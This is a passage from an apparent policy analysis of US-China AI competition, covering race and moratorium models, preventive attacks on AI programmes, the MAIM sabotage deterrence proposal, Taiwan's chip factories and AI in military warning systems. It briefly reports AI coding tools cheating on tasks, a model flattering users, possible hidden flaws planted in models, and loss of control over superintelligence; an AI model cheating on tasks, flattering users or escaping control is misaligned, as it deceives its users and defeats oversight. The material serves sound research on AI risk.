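| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Nobody knows the real values of μ or e, so these percentages are useful for comparison, not as forecasts. Halving enmity lowers the risk in every case. Adding teams usually raises it. The exception is when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a larger field is more likely to include a very capable team that can win without taking risks.

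Surprisingly, the race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is. When everyone knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but its safety depends on its lead over the second team, Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by going below s − Δ, so its chance of a successful AI would be less than s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e) to the second team, where e is its enmity toward the leader. The two values are equal when s = Δ/e, which is the highest safety the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to compete. A leader that is 0.3 ahead of a bitter rival (e = 1) can therefore choose a safety level of only 0.3, and it accepts a 70 percent chance of disaster to stay in front.

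### Whether rivals should know each other's progress

*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states racing to introduce a powerful military technology that could cause a disaster affecting all of them. In the model, revealing rivals' capabilities reduces competition if the states are far apart, but gives them more reason to take risks if they are close.

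They also varied how decisive the race is, meaning how much a small lead raises the chance of victory. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. The 2013 model describes an extremely decisive race, because the highest score always wins, however small the margin. An AI race would be less decisive, and probably less dangerous, if the loser could steal the winner's model or find ways to reduce the winner's advantage.

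The case for openness between the United States and China depends on how close their AI capabilities are. Knowing the gap may help both countries if one is far ahead, but it could make both hurry if they are nearly level. The two governments cannot tell in advance which applies, since they would have to compare their capabilities to find out.

In practice, each country knows something about the other's AI capabilities, but not everything. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) presents a model in which a developer's internal capabilities become visible to others only after it deploys them. This is closer to reality, where foreigners can test released AI models but not those still in the laboratory. The paper's model also assumes that a system creates no risk until it is deployed, which is doubtful because an AI agent can break into outside systems during testing.

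States can also cut safety by launching early. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) treats safety as something developers learn over time, at a rate λ. In one version, the probability that the technology is safe after a delay of τ is 1 − e^(−λτ), where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If λ were 0.2 a year, the chance of a safe system would be 33 percent after a two-year delay and 63 percent after five years. Waiting makes the technology safer for everyone, but it also gives a rival time to launch first.

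### When restraint is in a state's own interest

A common objection to stopping the development of superintelligence is that no government would agree to it, because each would gain by cheating. After the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a prohibition in October 2025, a writer at the American Enterprise Institute replied that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses game theory to argue that restraint can be in each state's interest. The paper has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute.

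In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution, and its AI is certain to be safe. A state that races and wins has a 15 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both countries. The 15 percent figure is a judgement based on expert surveys. In one survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 percent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 percent or more.

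Four other quantities matter:

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage over its rival.
- W is the winner's advantage, from 0 (both sides gain equally) to 1 (the loser gets nothing).
- C is the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- σ is technological uncertainty. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

The most important difference from the 2013 model is that C can be greater than 1. In the earlier model a disaster was never worse than a hated rival's victory, but Roussel and his co-authors allow it to be many times worse.

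For two equally capable states, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1, the formulas in the paper's appendix imply that both race whatever the other does if C is below about 1.6, as in a prisoner's dilemma. If C is between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, as in a stag hunt. Above 8.9, each pauses even if its rival races. A state that doesn't care about humanity would still behave like this if it feared a catastrophe that would destroy it along with everyone else.

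A smaller prize makes restraint easier. If W falls to 0.7, so that the loser keeps 30 percent of the value of winning, the two thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. If W stays at 1 but σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 2.2.

When one state leads, the laggard may race even while the leader pauses, because it has little hope of winning otherwise. If σ is again 0.1 and the leader would win 88 percent of the time when both make the same choice, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) also found that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader.

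The moratorium model has two weaknesses. First, when both states pause, one of them still goes on to build superintelligence, and does so safely, so the model compares a reckless race with a careful one rather than with a lasting ban. A government that doubted whether a pause would solve the safety problem would see less reason to pause. Second, σ measures how far luck decides the winner. The paper describes it as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in its equations someone always wins. The result therefore mostly confirms the earlier finding that less decisive races are safer.

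Governments also act on the danger they perceive, which may differ from the real danger. Roussel and colleagues argue that official concern is growing, citing the Bletchley Declaration on AI risks, which 28 countries signed in November 2023, and an international network of safety institutes that governments agreed to form in May 2024. Both came before Trump's second term. Rendall and colleagues write that his administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would share its makers' aims, and that staff cuts in early 2025 removed most of the federal employees who worked on AI.

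### The case that a race defeats itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) addressed Americans who want a government project to build superintelligence before China does. For the sake of argument, they accepted these advocates' main assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments would understand this and put their own survival first. They then argued that if both assumptions hold, racing is a mistake.

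China would see the American project as a threat to its survival, and might attack it or steal its results. Even if the United States avoided both, it could lose control of the system it had built, which would be especially dangerous if that system could defeat every army in the world. A decisive military lead would require AI to improve extremely fast, because gradual progress would give other countries time to catch up. But such fast progress would make a loss of control more likely, because developers would have little time to work out how to control each new system.

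Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the democracy it was meant to protect. A few people in one company or one part of the government would control a weapon stronger than the rest of the state, which would make a coup much easier. A race would also make development secret and hurried, so elected politicians would have less chance to prevent a coup.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, a mutual race is worth 1, restraining alone is worth 2 and racing alone is worth 0. The last two numbers appear to be swapped, because as printed they make restraint the best choice in every case, which contradicts the paper's own description of the game. Once they are switched, restraint is the better choice if the chance that the rival will also restrain itself is above one in nine. A stag hunt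 can also have payoffs of 4 for mutual restraint, 3 for racing alone, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for restraining alone, and then the chance must be above two in three. How much the two countries need to trust each other therefore depends on how bad they think a race would be.

Another of their examples shows how distrust could defeat restraint. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it holds back. It considers the two outcomes equally bad. A state that cares only about survival will then go ahead, even though this may endanger everyone. It would hold back if it put the chance of China building one below 10 percent.

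The conclusion depends largely on the assumption that both governments want security above all. A state that wants only to be safe has little to gain from racing against a rival that has stopped, but one that wants to dominate may prefer to race alone, especially if it thinks it can control what it builds. That preference brings back the prisoner's dilemma. The Trump administration's stated goal of global dominance in AI is at least a reason to doubt the assumption. A race can also bring benefits before it ends, since each new model earns money and has military uses. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report cited by Roussel and colleagues, accounts for these early benefits.

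### The triple risk

The title of the article by Rendall and colleagues refers to three ways the United States could suffer from a race: it could lose, provoke a war, or join everyone else in losing control of AI. The last danger sets an AI race apart from earlier arms races. A country that falls behind in missiles can try to catch up, but there may be no second chance for anyone after losing control of a superintelligence.

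They say a race would make this more likely in several ways. It would take time, money and people away from safety research. It would encourage secrecy, which makes public debate harder, and stop American and Chinese researchers from working together. It could also lead officials to accept more risk. The article quotes Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind.

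Competition can produce a disaster even if most developers are careful. If each decides for itself whether a system is safe enough to release, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system to be safe, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one of them releases it. The real number of developers may be much larger, since a 2020 survey found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

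Leopold Aschenbrenner drew the opposite lesson from the danger of losing control. In *Situational Awareness* he argued that the United States should build a large lead so that it could later slow down and give up part of that lead for safety. The 2013 model partly supports him, because in it a leader with a bigger advantage chooses more safety. But the model starts with the lead already in place, whereas a real country has to race to get one. Rendall and his co-authors reply that Aschenbrenner assumes both that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

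One recommendation is for the United States to do safety research on its own and then share it. No country benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so even competitors have a reason to share methods of preventing it. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, is an author of both this article and the moratorium paper, so they should not count as two independent opinions.

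### Pressure on safety commitments

The best evidence that competition weakens safety comes from companies. In the RAND collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage points out that by 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all published safety policies that allowed them to relax their safeguards if other developers relaxed theirs. Such a policy can keep a careful company from losing out to careless ones, but it could also lead a company to lower its standards because it misjudged a rival.

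Anthropic went further in February 2026. It had promised to stop developing its models if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This resembles the 2013 model, in which the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows. Anthropic has presented itself as unusually concerned about safety, so the change is a sign of how strong the pressure has become.

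Brundage also sees signs of haste in the companies' products. OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users excessively, and users found that Anthropic's Claude Code and other programming tools sometimes cheated on tasks. He accepts that companies may now test their models faster partly because they have become better at it. But if that were the only reason, he argues, they would be fixing more of the known problems before release. His argument is reasonable, though these two examples are not enough to establish how much of the problem was due to competition.

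These companies compete mainly with one another, and most of the leading ones are American. China comes up mainly as an argument against regulation. According to Rendall and colleagues, critics of AI rules, including the Trump administration, warn that regulation would make the United States lose ground to competitors. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote in August 2026 that it was important to speed up American innovation and slow the country's rivals. In September, while others were calling for a slowdown, Trump insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead. His slogan that whoever wins AI wins implies that second place is worth nothing. In the moratorium model, that belief corresponds to a W of 1, the value at which restraint is hardest.

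Under this kind of political pressure, a government that fears coming second may decide not to require safety tests. That can weaken safety even if the government never orders a laboratory to cut its tests. It is hard to measure how often this happens, because the companies that cite competition with China also have commercial reasons to oppose regulation.

### Whether faster development would be safer

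Sarah Kreps opposes slowing down because she thinks fast, open development would shorten the uncertain period before AGI. She also thinks AGI could help prevent wars. Leaders could use it to predict how a rival would interpret a blockade or what damage sanctions would do at home. If both sides ran similar simulations, they might at least agree on the likely consequences of a move. She accepts that such systems could make mistakes or reinforce leaders' false assumptions, and she wants armed forces to start testing them early to learn how they fail.

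Kreps supports her case with the early Cold War, when uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. But those crises all came after the invention of the atomic bomb. They show that uncertainty between nuclear powers is dangerous, but give little reason to expect that AGI would end the uncertainty. Her confidence in openness also conflicts with the finding by Emery-Xu and colleagues that rivals may compete harder when they learn they are nearly level. Better information could reduce the risk of a war caused by mutual optimism and still encourage both countries to cut corners on safety.

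Brundage thinks speed itself is the problem. Developers don't yet understand the systems they build or know how to control them reliably. In his view, the best argument that a current model is safe has usually been that it is not clever enough to do much harm. As models improve, that argument stops working and safety comes to depend on the developers' safeguards, which competition tends to weaken. Governments would also have little time to adapt. The United States and the Soviet Union spent many years of the Cold War working out ideas such as mutual deterrence, while an AI developer's position can change within weeks.

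The disagreement also depends on how soon AGI will arrive. If it is decades away, as Kreps assumed, going faster could spare the two countries many years of dangerous guesswork. On Brundage's much shorter timetable, it would remove at most a year or two of uncertainty and leave the people trying to make the systems safe with that much less time.

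## When a state might attack a rival's AI programme

A government that expects to lose an AI race could try to stop its rival instead of speeding up. It might corrupt a training run, the long computation that produces a new model. It might also cut the power to a data centre or fire missiles at it. Such a preventive attack aims to keep a rival from becoming stronger later, and a government may consider one even if the rival has no plan to use force now.

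### Promises that nobody can enforce

Fearon's second explanation for war, that states cannot trust each other to keep a bargain, fits this case closely. Suppose a declining state and its rising rival are dividing benefits worth 100 this year and 900 over all later years. The declining state has a 60 percent chance of winning a war today, but only 10 percent once its rival has grown stronger. Each side loses 100 by fighting, and the winner takes all present and future benefits. Fighting now is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 100 = 500 to the declining state and 300 to its rival, so both would do better with a peaceful split of 600 to 400.

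But the rival can hand over only 100 of that 600 this year and has to promise the rest. Once the rival is strong, it has no reason to keep that promise. A war would then be worth 0.1 × 900 − 100 = −10 to the declining state, which would rather get nothing than fight. Both governments can foresee this, so the declining state attacks at once, although neither has misjudged the other's strength.

Either country could be the one that expects to decline. China might fear an American superintelligence, and the United States might fear that China was about to overtake it. The most important promise is that the winner will leave the loser alone, but a decisive strategic advantage would remove the outside pressure that makes governments keep such promises. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy think tank, considers one way around this in *Crucial Considerations in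 ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence). The United States could write into its AI's basic instructions that the system must never help overthrow a foreign government and must block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. Delaney thinks Washington may be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. He also points out that a dominant United States might find overthrowing the Chinese government more trouble than it was worth, but Beijing could hardly rely on that for its survival.

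RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* models two states trying to restrain themselves. It found that checking for cheating deters less as AGI approaches, because little time remains to punish a cheater.

Whether a state has reason to attack also depends on how suddenly AI changes the balance of power. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), a defence website's account of a paper on AI and power, compares gradual and abrupt change. If AI brings gradual benefits, a trailing country loses more from a war than from falling somewhat behind. If the benefits are abrupt and decisive, it has a strong reason to act before they arrive.

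### A simple condition for attack

A short formula can show how a government might weigh an attack. Let q be the chance, as that government sees it, that its rival will gain a decisive advantage. Let s be the chance that an attack would prevent this, L the loss if nothing prevents it, and C the expected cost of retaliation. Without an attack, the expected loss is q × L. With one, it is q × (1 − s) × L + C. The attack therefore looks worthwhile if

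q × s × L > C

Suppose L is 100, s is 0.4 and C is 20. An attack then looks worthwhile if q is above 0.5. A government that correctly puts q at 0.3 expects an attack to save 12, which is less than C, so it holds back. If it wrongly puts q at 0.6, it expects to save 24 and attacks. An error of that size is plausible when experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive.

The other numbers are just as uncertain. If L were 200 instead of 100, the threshold for q would fall to 0.25. The risk of nuclear war would raise the threshold. If a nuclear war meant a loss of 1,000 and the attack had a 2 percent chance of starting one, C would rise from 20 to 40, and the attack would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to gain a decisive advantage.

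Smaller attacks have lower thresholds. A secret cyberattack might have only a 10 percent chance of success, but if its expected cost were 2, it would look worthwhile at any q above 0.2. The government that rejected a missile strike at q = 0.3 would therefore approve the cyberattack. It may also underestimate C, since the victim may treat the cyberattack as the first move in a war.

The formula leaves out the chance that an attack makes matters worse. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by starting a larger, secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. A country whose data centres had been attacked might likewise decide that it needed superintelligence even more.

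American officials considered a similar attack in the early 1960s, to cripple China's nuclear programme before it could build a bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy's envoy sounded out Khrushchev about acting together, but Khrushchev showed no interest. A State Department study in 1964 concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify a risky attack. President Johnson's advisers decided against one that September, and China tested its first bomb a month later. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but it contained enriched uranium, so bombing the plant they suspected of making plutonium might not have stopped the test.

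The comparison is only partly reassuring. Washington held back because it expected to remain much stronger than China. A government that expected superintelligence to give its rival permanent dominance would not have that reason for restraint.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some writers think the threat of attack could make the rivalry safer. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposed a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI.

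The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could destroy it in return. MAIM uses the threat of sabotage to deter bids for AI dominance. A state has reason to stop a rival that is approaching superintelligence, whether it expects the rival to control the new system or lose control of it. If each government expects the other to sabotage any such project, neither has much reason to start one.

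Their example of an escalation ladder runs from spying to open conflict:

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading developers' messages and breaking into their phones |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing a model, spoiling a training run or making chips fail more often |
| Overt sabotage | Deleting code and disabling data centres or power plants by cyberattack |
| Military strikes | Destroying data centres or the power plants that supply them |
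| Wider hostilities | Attacking many data centres at once or threatening targets unrelated to AI |

A government would normally start near the top of this list and move down only if milder measures failed. Hendrycks and his co-authors think military strikes would probably be unnecessary. Their model for covert sabotage is Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges in Iran's nuclear programme.

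Hendrycks and colleagues believe that MAIM already describes the position of the two countries, because AI projects are easy to sabotage, but that governments would have to work to keep it stable. They recommend several measures:

- Each side should make clear which acts belong to which stage, so that nobody mistakes sabotage for the start of a general war.
- Neither should bury or fortify its largest data centres. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar vulnerability in 1972, when they agreed to limit their missile defences.
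- Both should build large data centres far from cities and improve their cyberweapons, so that they have alternatives to missiles.
- Both should keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, which may not respond to threats.
- Inspections should distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary commercial services. AI systems might one day do the inspecting and report only whether a site complied, without revealing its secrets.

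They see the resulting standoff as temporary. It would delay AI development and give governments that wanted to continue a reason to open their projects to inspection.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND study, gives the idea some theoretical support. It modelled the United States and China as players in a series of games and found that mutual sabotage was the dominant equilibrium. But allowing pre-emptive strikes made the contest less stable. As with other race models, the result depends on the payoffs the modeller chooses.

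### Seeing the danger in time

Deterrence by sabotage, the idea behind MAIM, requires each government to know roughly what the other is building. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr finds it hard to imagine that intelligence about a rival's progress would be reliable enough to justify starting a war. The paper restates the main objections to MAIM that he, Rehman and Mueller raised for RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025).

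*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how a mistake could lead a state to consider an attack. One government starts hiding its most advanced work. The other wrongly concludes that a particular data centre is training the most powerful AI system yet, and considers firing missiles at it to keep its threat credible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could lead to nuclear war.

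Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that AI companies are easy to spy on, and that in most cases an undisclosed flaw in the messaging program Slack or in the iPhone would be enough. Delaney also expects China to follow American technical work closely, but says that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than stealing the plans for it. Many influential people in China doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence, so Beijing might have accurate reports from an American laboratory and still see no danger until it was too late.

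MAIM relies on spying being easy, so it works better if companies' defences stay weak. Hendrycks and his co-authors advise against trying to make American laboratories proof against Chinese spies. They think it would take years and drive out many researchers, including the large number who are Chinese citizens. But a government that can read a laboratory's messages may also be able to steal its models. It could then catch up without attacking anything, if it had the chips to run them.

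The critics also say there is no obvious point at which to attack, because AI improves gradually, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event. The best candidate for a red line is what Hendrycks and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems take over AI research completely. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. But a company could approach this by automating a few more tasks each month, and no single month's progress would seem to justify a war.

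Delaney collected replies to this objection and others, drawing partly on an answer to critics that Hendrycks wrote with Adam Khoja. One reply is that deterrence can work without a clear line. Russia does not know exactly what would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is probably more careful than it would be if no NATO country ever fired. Another reply is that an attacker can reveal its limits gradually, starting with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which leaves time to negotiate.

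This second reply works only if the victim understands what has happened. Hendrycks and his co-authors like covert sabotage partly because training runs often fail for unclear reasons, which gives a saboteur cover. If American engineers blame a software bug, nobody in Washington learns that Beijing is serious. To send a warning, a saboteur has to give up some of that cover, and with it some protection from retaliation.

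Timing is also difficult. Gradual progress gives a rival little reason to attack, but if AI improves too quickly, the rival has no time to respond. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably be slow enough for China to notice and act. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI systems doing research might compress ten years of progress into one. A government would then have a year to notice the change, agree on what it meant and carry out an attack, while its information went out of date ten times as fast as usual.

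### Whether sabotage would work

Mazarr argues that the threat behind MAIM isn't credible, because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and his co-authors point out that most computing power for AI is in large data centres, which cannot currently be defended against hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building them underground would take three to five times as long and cost several hundred billion dollars. Saboteurs could also interfere during construction.

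Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Iran hit only a few commercial sites, which were close to its territory and in countries without nuclear weapons, so the attacks provide little evidence of whether China could disable the American AI industry.

Even a successful campaign might only delay the rival. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that better algorithms and chips do not depend on any particular building. As training becomes more efficient and developers learn to spread it across many sites, they will eventually be able to surpass today's best models without enormous data centres. Delaney replies that moving to scattered or fortified sites would take time, during which China might catch up. China could also plant hidden flaws in American models,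 or merely claim to have, and the American armed forces might then be afraid to use them.

MAIM depends heavily on cyberattacks because they are the main alternative to missiles. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that states have rarely used them to cause severe, precisely targeted damage, even during wars between countries with strong cyber forces. Stuxnet slowed Iran's nuclear programme but did not end it. A leading AI project may also have thousands of AI systems looking for flaws in its own software, which could make it harder to attack. If cyberattacks stopped working, a government that still wanted to prevent a rival's breakthrough would have only missiles left.

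RAND researchers have proposed nearly the opposite approach. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, whichever country develops AGI first. Mazarr similarly favours restraint, reassurance and resilience. In the condition for attack, an industry that can recover quickly lowers s, the chance that sabotage succeeds, and good defences against a rival's new weapons lower L, the loss from falling behind, so both make attacks less tempting. But protecting data centres could calm a government that fears being attacked and still alarm one that fears being dominated. In MAIM, such protection looks like preparation to build superintelligence, and a rival may decide to strike before the work is finished.

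### The effect of nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons can remove the motive for a preventive attack. If China expects its nuclear forces to survive anything an American superintelligence could do, it can deter the United States without attacking its data centres. Delaney thinks even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. A state can cut its nuclear control systems off from outside networks, and if an attempt to disable its missiles missed a few dozen warheads, the state could still fire them.

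Hendrycks and his co-authors are less sure that nuclear arsenals would remain secure. They suggest that AI might locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or help build an effective missile defence. A government that believed this would have a much stronger motive to attack, but it would be considering the attack while its rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons.

The threat of retaliation is the main reason to doubt that China would go beyond cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage. Missile strikes on American soil would risk nuclear war, and Delaney notes that no nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct conflict. He also considers more extreme attacks, including a nuclear explosion high in the atmosphere. Its electromagnetic pulse could wreck power grids and electronics across the United States and set back AI development by years. But this would be a nuclear attack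 on the whole country, and it is hard to see how China could expect to lose less from it than from negotiating.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are undecided about MAIM. A standoff would give countries more time to make AI safer, but it could fail violently, especially if some official never understood or accepted the threat. It might also encourage each country to train AI systems to seek power over the other, which could make those systems harder to control. But they argue that an unrestrained race also risks nuclear war, and they cannot say which risk is larger. They are more confident about cooperation, which could make use of any time gained through deterrence.

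### How likely an attack is

Delaney is unusual in putting numbers on the argument. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would act against American AI and delay it by at least six months. He gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as its supporters expect.

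The same figures imply a 17 percent chance (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. The attack might be a cyberattack, and refusing to back down would not necessarily mean war. All three numbers are one person's judgement, and they aren't fully independent, because China is less likely to act if it expects fierce retaliation. Still, anyone who accepts them as an argument for MAIM also has to accept a substantial risk of a dangerous confrontation.

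In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), also published as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash set out the factors that push leaders towards preventive war and applied them to AGI in three scenarios. According to the abstract, they found that the probability of war was low in absolute terms and that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one.

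That second finding reverses the usual picture of MAIM, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader. The leader may be more dangerous, because it would know that AGI was possible, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. The leader might also use its AGI to plan a more effective attack or to defend itself against retaliation. An American government that reached AGI first could have to decide whether to attack China's programme, as Kennedy and Johnson did over the Chinese bomb. It would have better weapons than they had, but also more to lose.

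The low probability of war in Burdette and Demelash need not conflict with Delaney's higher figures, since his include cyberattacks and sabotage that may never lead to war. Both estimates depend on what leaders believe. Import AI, a newsletter on AI research, summarised Burdette and Demelash's answer to whether the race makes war more likely as yes, if people believe in powerful AI. Anyone briefing a government therefore faces a dilemma, because persuading officials to take powerful AI seriously may make them more willing to attack, but officials who don't take it seriously will be unprepared for it.

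Uncertainty might also either strengthen the pressure to attack or discourage leaders from taking great risks, according to a RAND paper on preventive action, summarised in Spanish under the title *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a RAND report, describes a series of exercises in which participants advised a simulated US national security adviser during an AI crisis. Those who believed that the first country to develop AGI would gain a lasting advantage argued for a more aggressive response. This fits the theory, though the participants knew that nobody would retaliate.

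RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduced Breakwater, a game about preventive attack in which players compete to develop AI and may use cyberattacks, military force or other hostile measures to slow each other down. RAND wants to learn when players resort to such attacks, how their beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. It describes the results as initial observations and hypotheses from early plays. The game may reveal motives that theorists have missed, but a few sessions cannot show how often real governments would attack.

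### Taiwan's chip factories

An attack on American AI could target chip factories in Taiwan. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes the most advanced ones, mostly in Taiwan. The island is about 130 kilometres from mainland China at the nearest point, and Beijing claims it as Chinese territory. TSMC has started production in Arizona, but American AI companies still depend heavily on a few Taiwanese factories.

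Taiwan's chip factories are an obvious target for a state that wants to slow its rival. They are fragile, they take years to build, and destroying them would not mean bombing an American city. American export controls may make them a more attractive target, because the less China can buy from TSMC, the less it would lose if the factories stopped working. China would still lose a great deal, because its phone and car industries use Taiwanese chips. An attack on Taiwan could also bring the United States into a war.

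Destroying a chip factory would also take time to affect AI development, because chips already in data centres would keep running. It could matter in a race lasting several years but would hardly stop a project that was months from success. A government that believed superintelligence was very close would have more reason to attack the data centres themselves.

Taiwan's factories could also give China a motive to take the island, though capturing them might be of little use. In 2022 Taiwan's intelligence chief, Chen Ming-tong, said that TSMC could not keep producing advanced chips without foreign equipment, such as lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML. China would gain more by denying the chips to the United States than by making them itself. Some Americans have also considered denying chips to a rival. In 2021 Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed in *Parameters*, the US Army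 War College's journal, that Taiwan deter an invasion by threatening to destroy TSMC's factories.

Beijing's claim to Taiwan is much older than the AI industry, and chips are unlikely to be its main reason for a war, but they could affect the timing. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the United States to make more of its own advanced chips so that it no longer depends on Taiwan. If that succeeds, China will lose a way to hurt American AI, and a Chinese leader who was already considering an invasion might prefer to act first. The United States might also become less willing to defend Taiwan, or Beijing might believe that it had.

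A war over Taiwan that began for reasons unrelated to AI could also make an attack on American data centres more likely. Delaney thinks such attacks would seem less outlandish once fighting had started. Many of the consequences that normally deter an attack would already have happened. If L is 100 and s is 0.4, lowering C from 20 to 8 reduces the threshold for q from 0.5 to 0.2. A government that correctly put the chance of its rival's dominance at 0.3 would then attack during the war, though it would have held back in peacetime.

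## How AI in military decisions can speed up a crisis

A government deciding whether to attack, or whether it is under attack, relies on a chain of people and machines. Sensors detect something, analysts interpret it, advisers set out options, a leader chooses one and the armed forces carry it out. Armed forces are adding AI all along this chain. AI can catch human mistakes, but its own mistakes may spread before anyone has time to notice them.

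### From sensor to order

Mistakes in nuclear warning leave the least time to correct them. A missile launched from the United States would take about half an hour to reach China, and one from a nearby submarine could arrive much sooner. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect five American missiles heading for the Soviet Union. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported the warning as a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radar had detected nothing. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as rocket launches.

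AI could make such errors rarer by comparing data from many sensors. But developers have no recordings of a real nuclear attack, so they have to train it on simulated ones. Combining the data can also hide an error. Petrov could check the satellites against the radar because the two systems were separate. If one AI program interprets both, a single fault can make both appear to show an attack.

The probability that an alarm is real also depends on how likely an attack was beforehand. Suppose a system detects 99 percent of real attacks and raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is one in a million, only about 1 percent of alarms are real. If the chance is one in a thousand, as a leader might believe in a severe crisis, 91 percent are real. A leader who believes the chance is one in a thousand when it is really one in 100,000 will be 91 percent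 sure of an attack after an alarm, although the true probability is 9 percent. A misperception about the rival can therefore make a false alarm convincing even if the warning system works as designed.

AI also helps to identify targets, as in Project Maven and the PLA's exercises. It can search far more drone video than human analysts. But a commander may see only a label on a screen, with little idea of how the software chose it. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence system classified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot's crew, who had little time to decide and had learned in training to trust the system, shot the jet down and killed both airmen. Crews can also misidentify aircraft when the computer is right. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computer had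 correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them.

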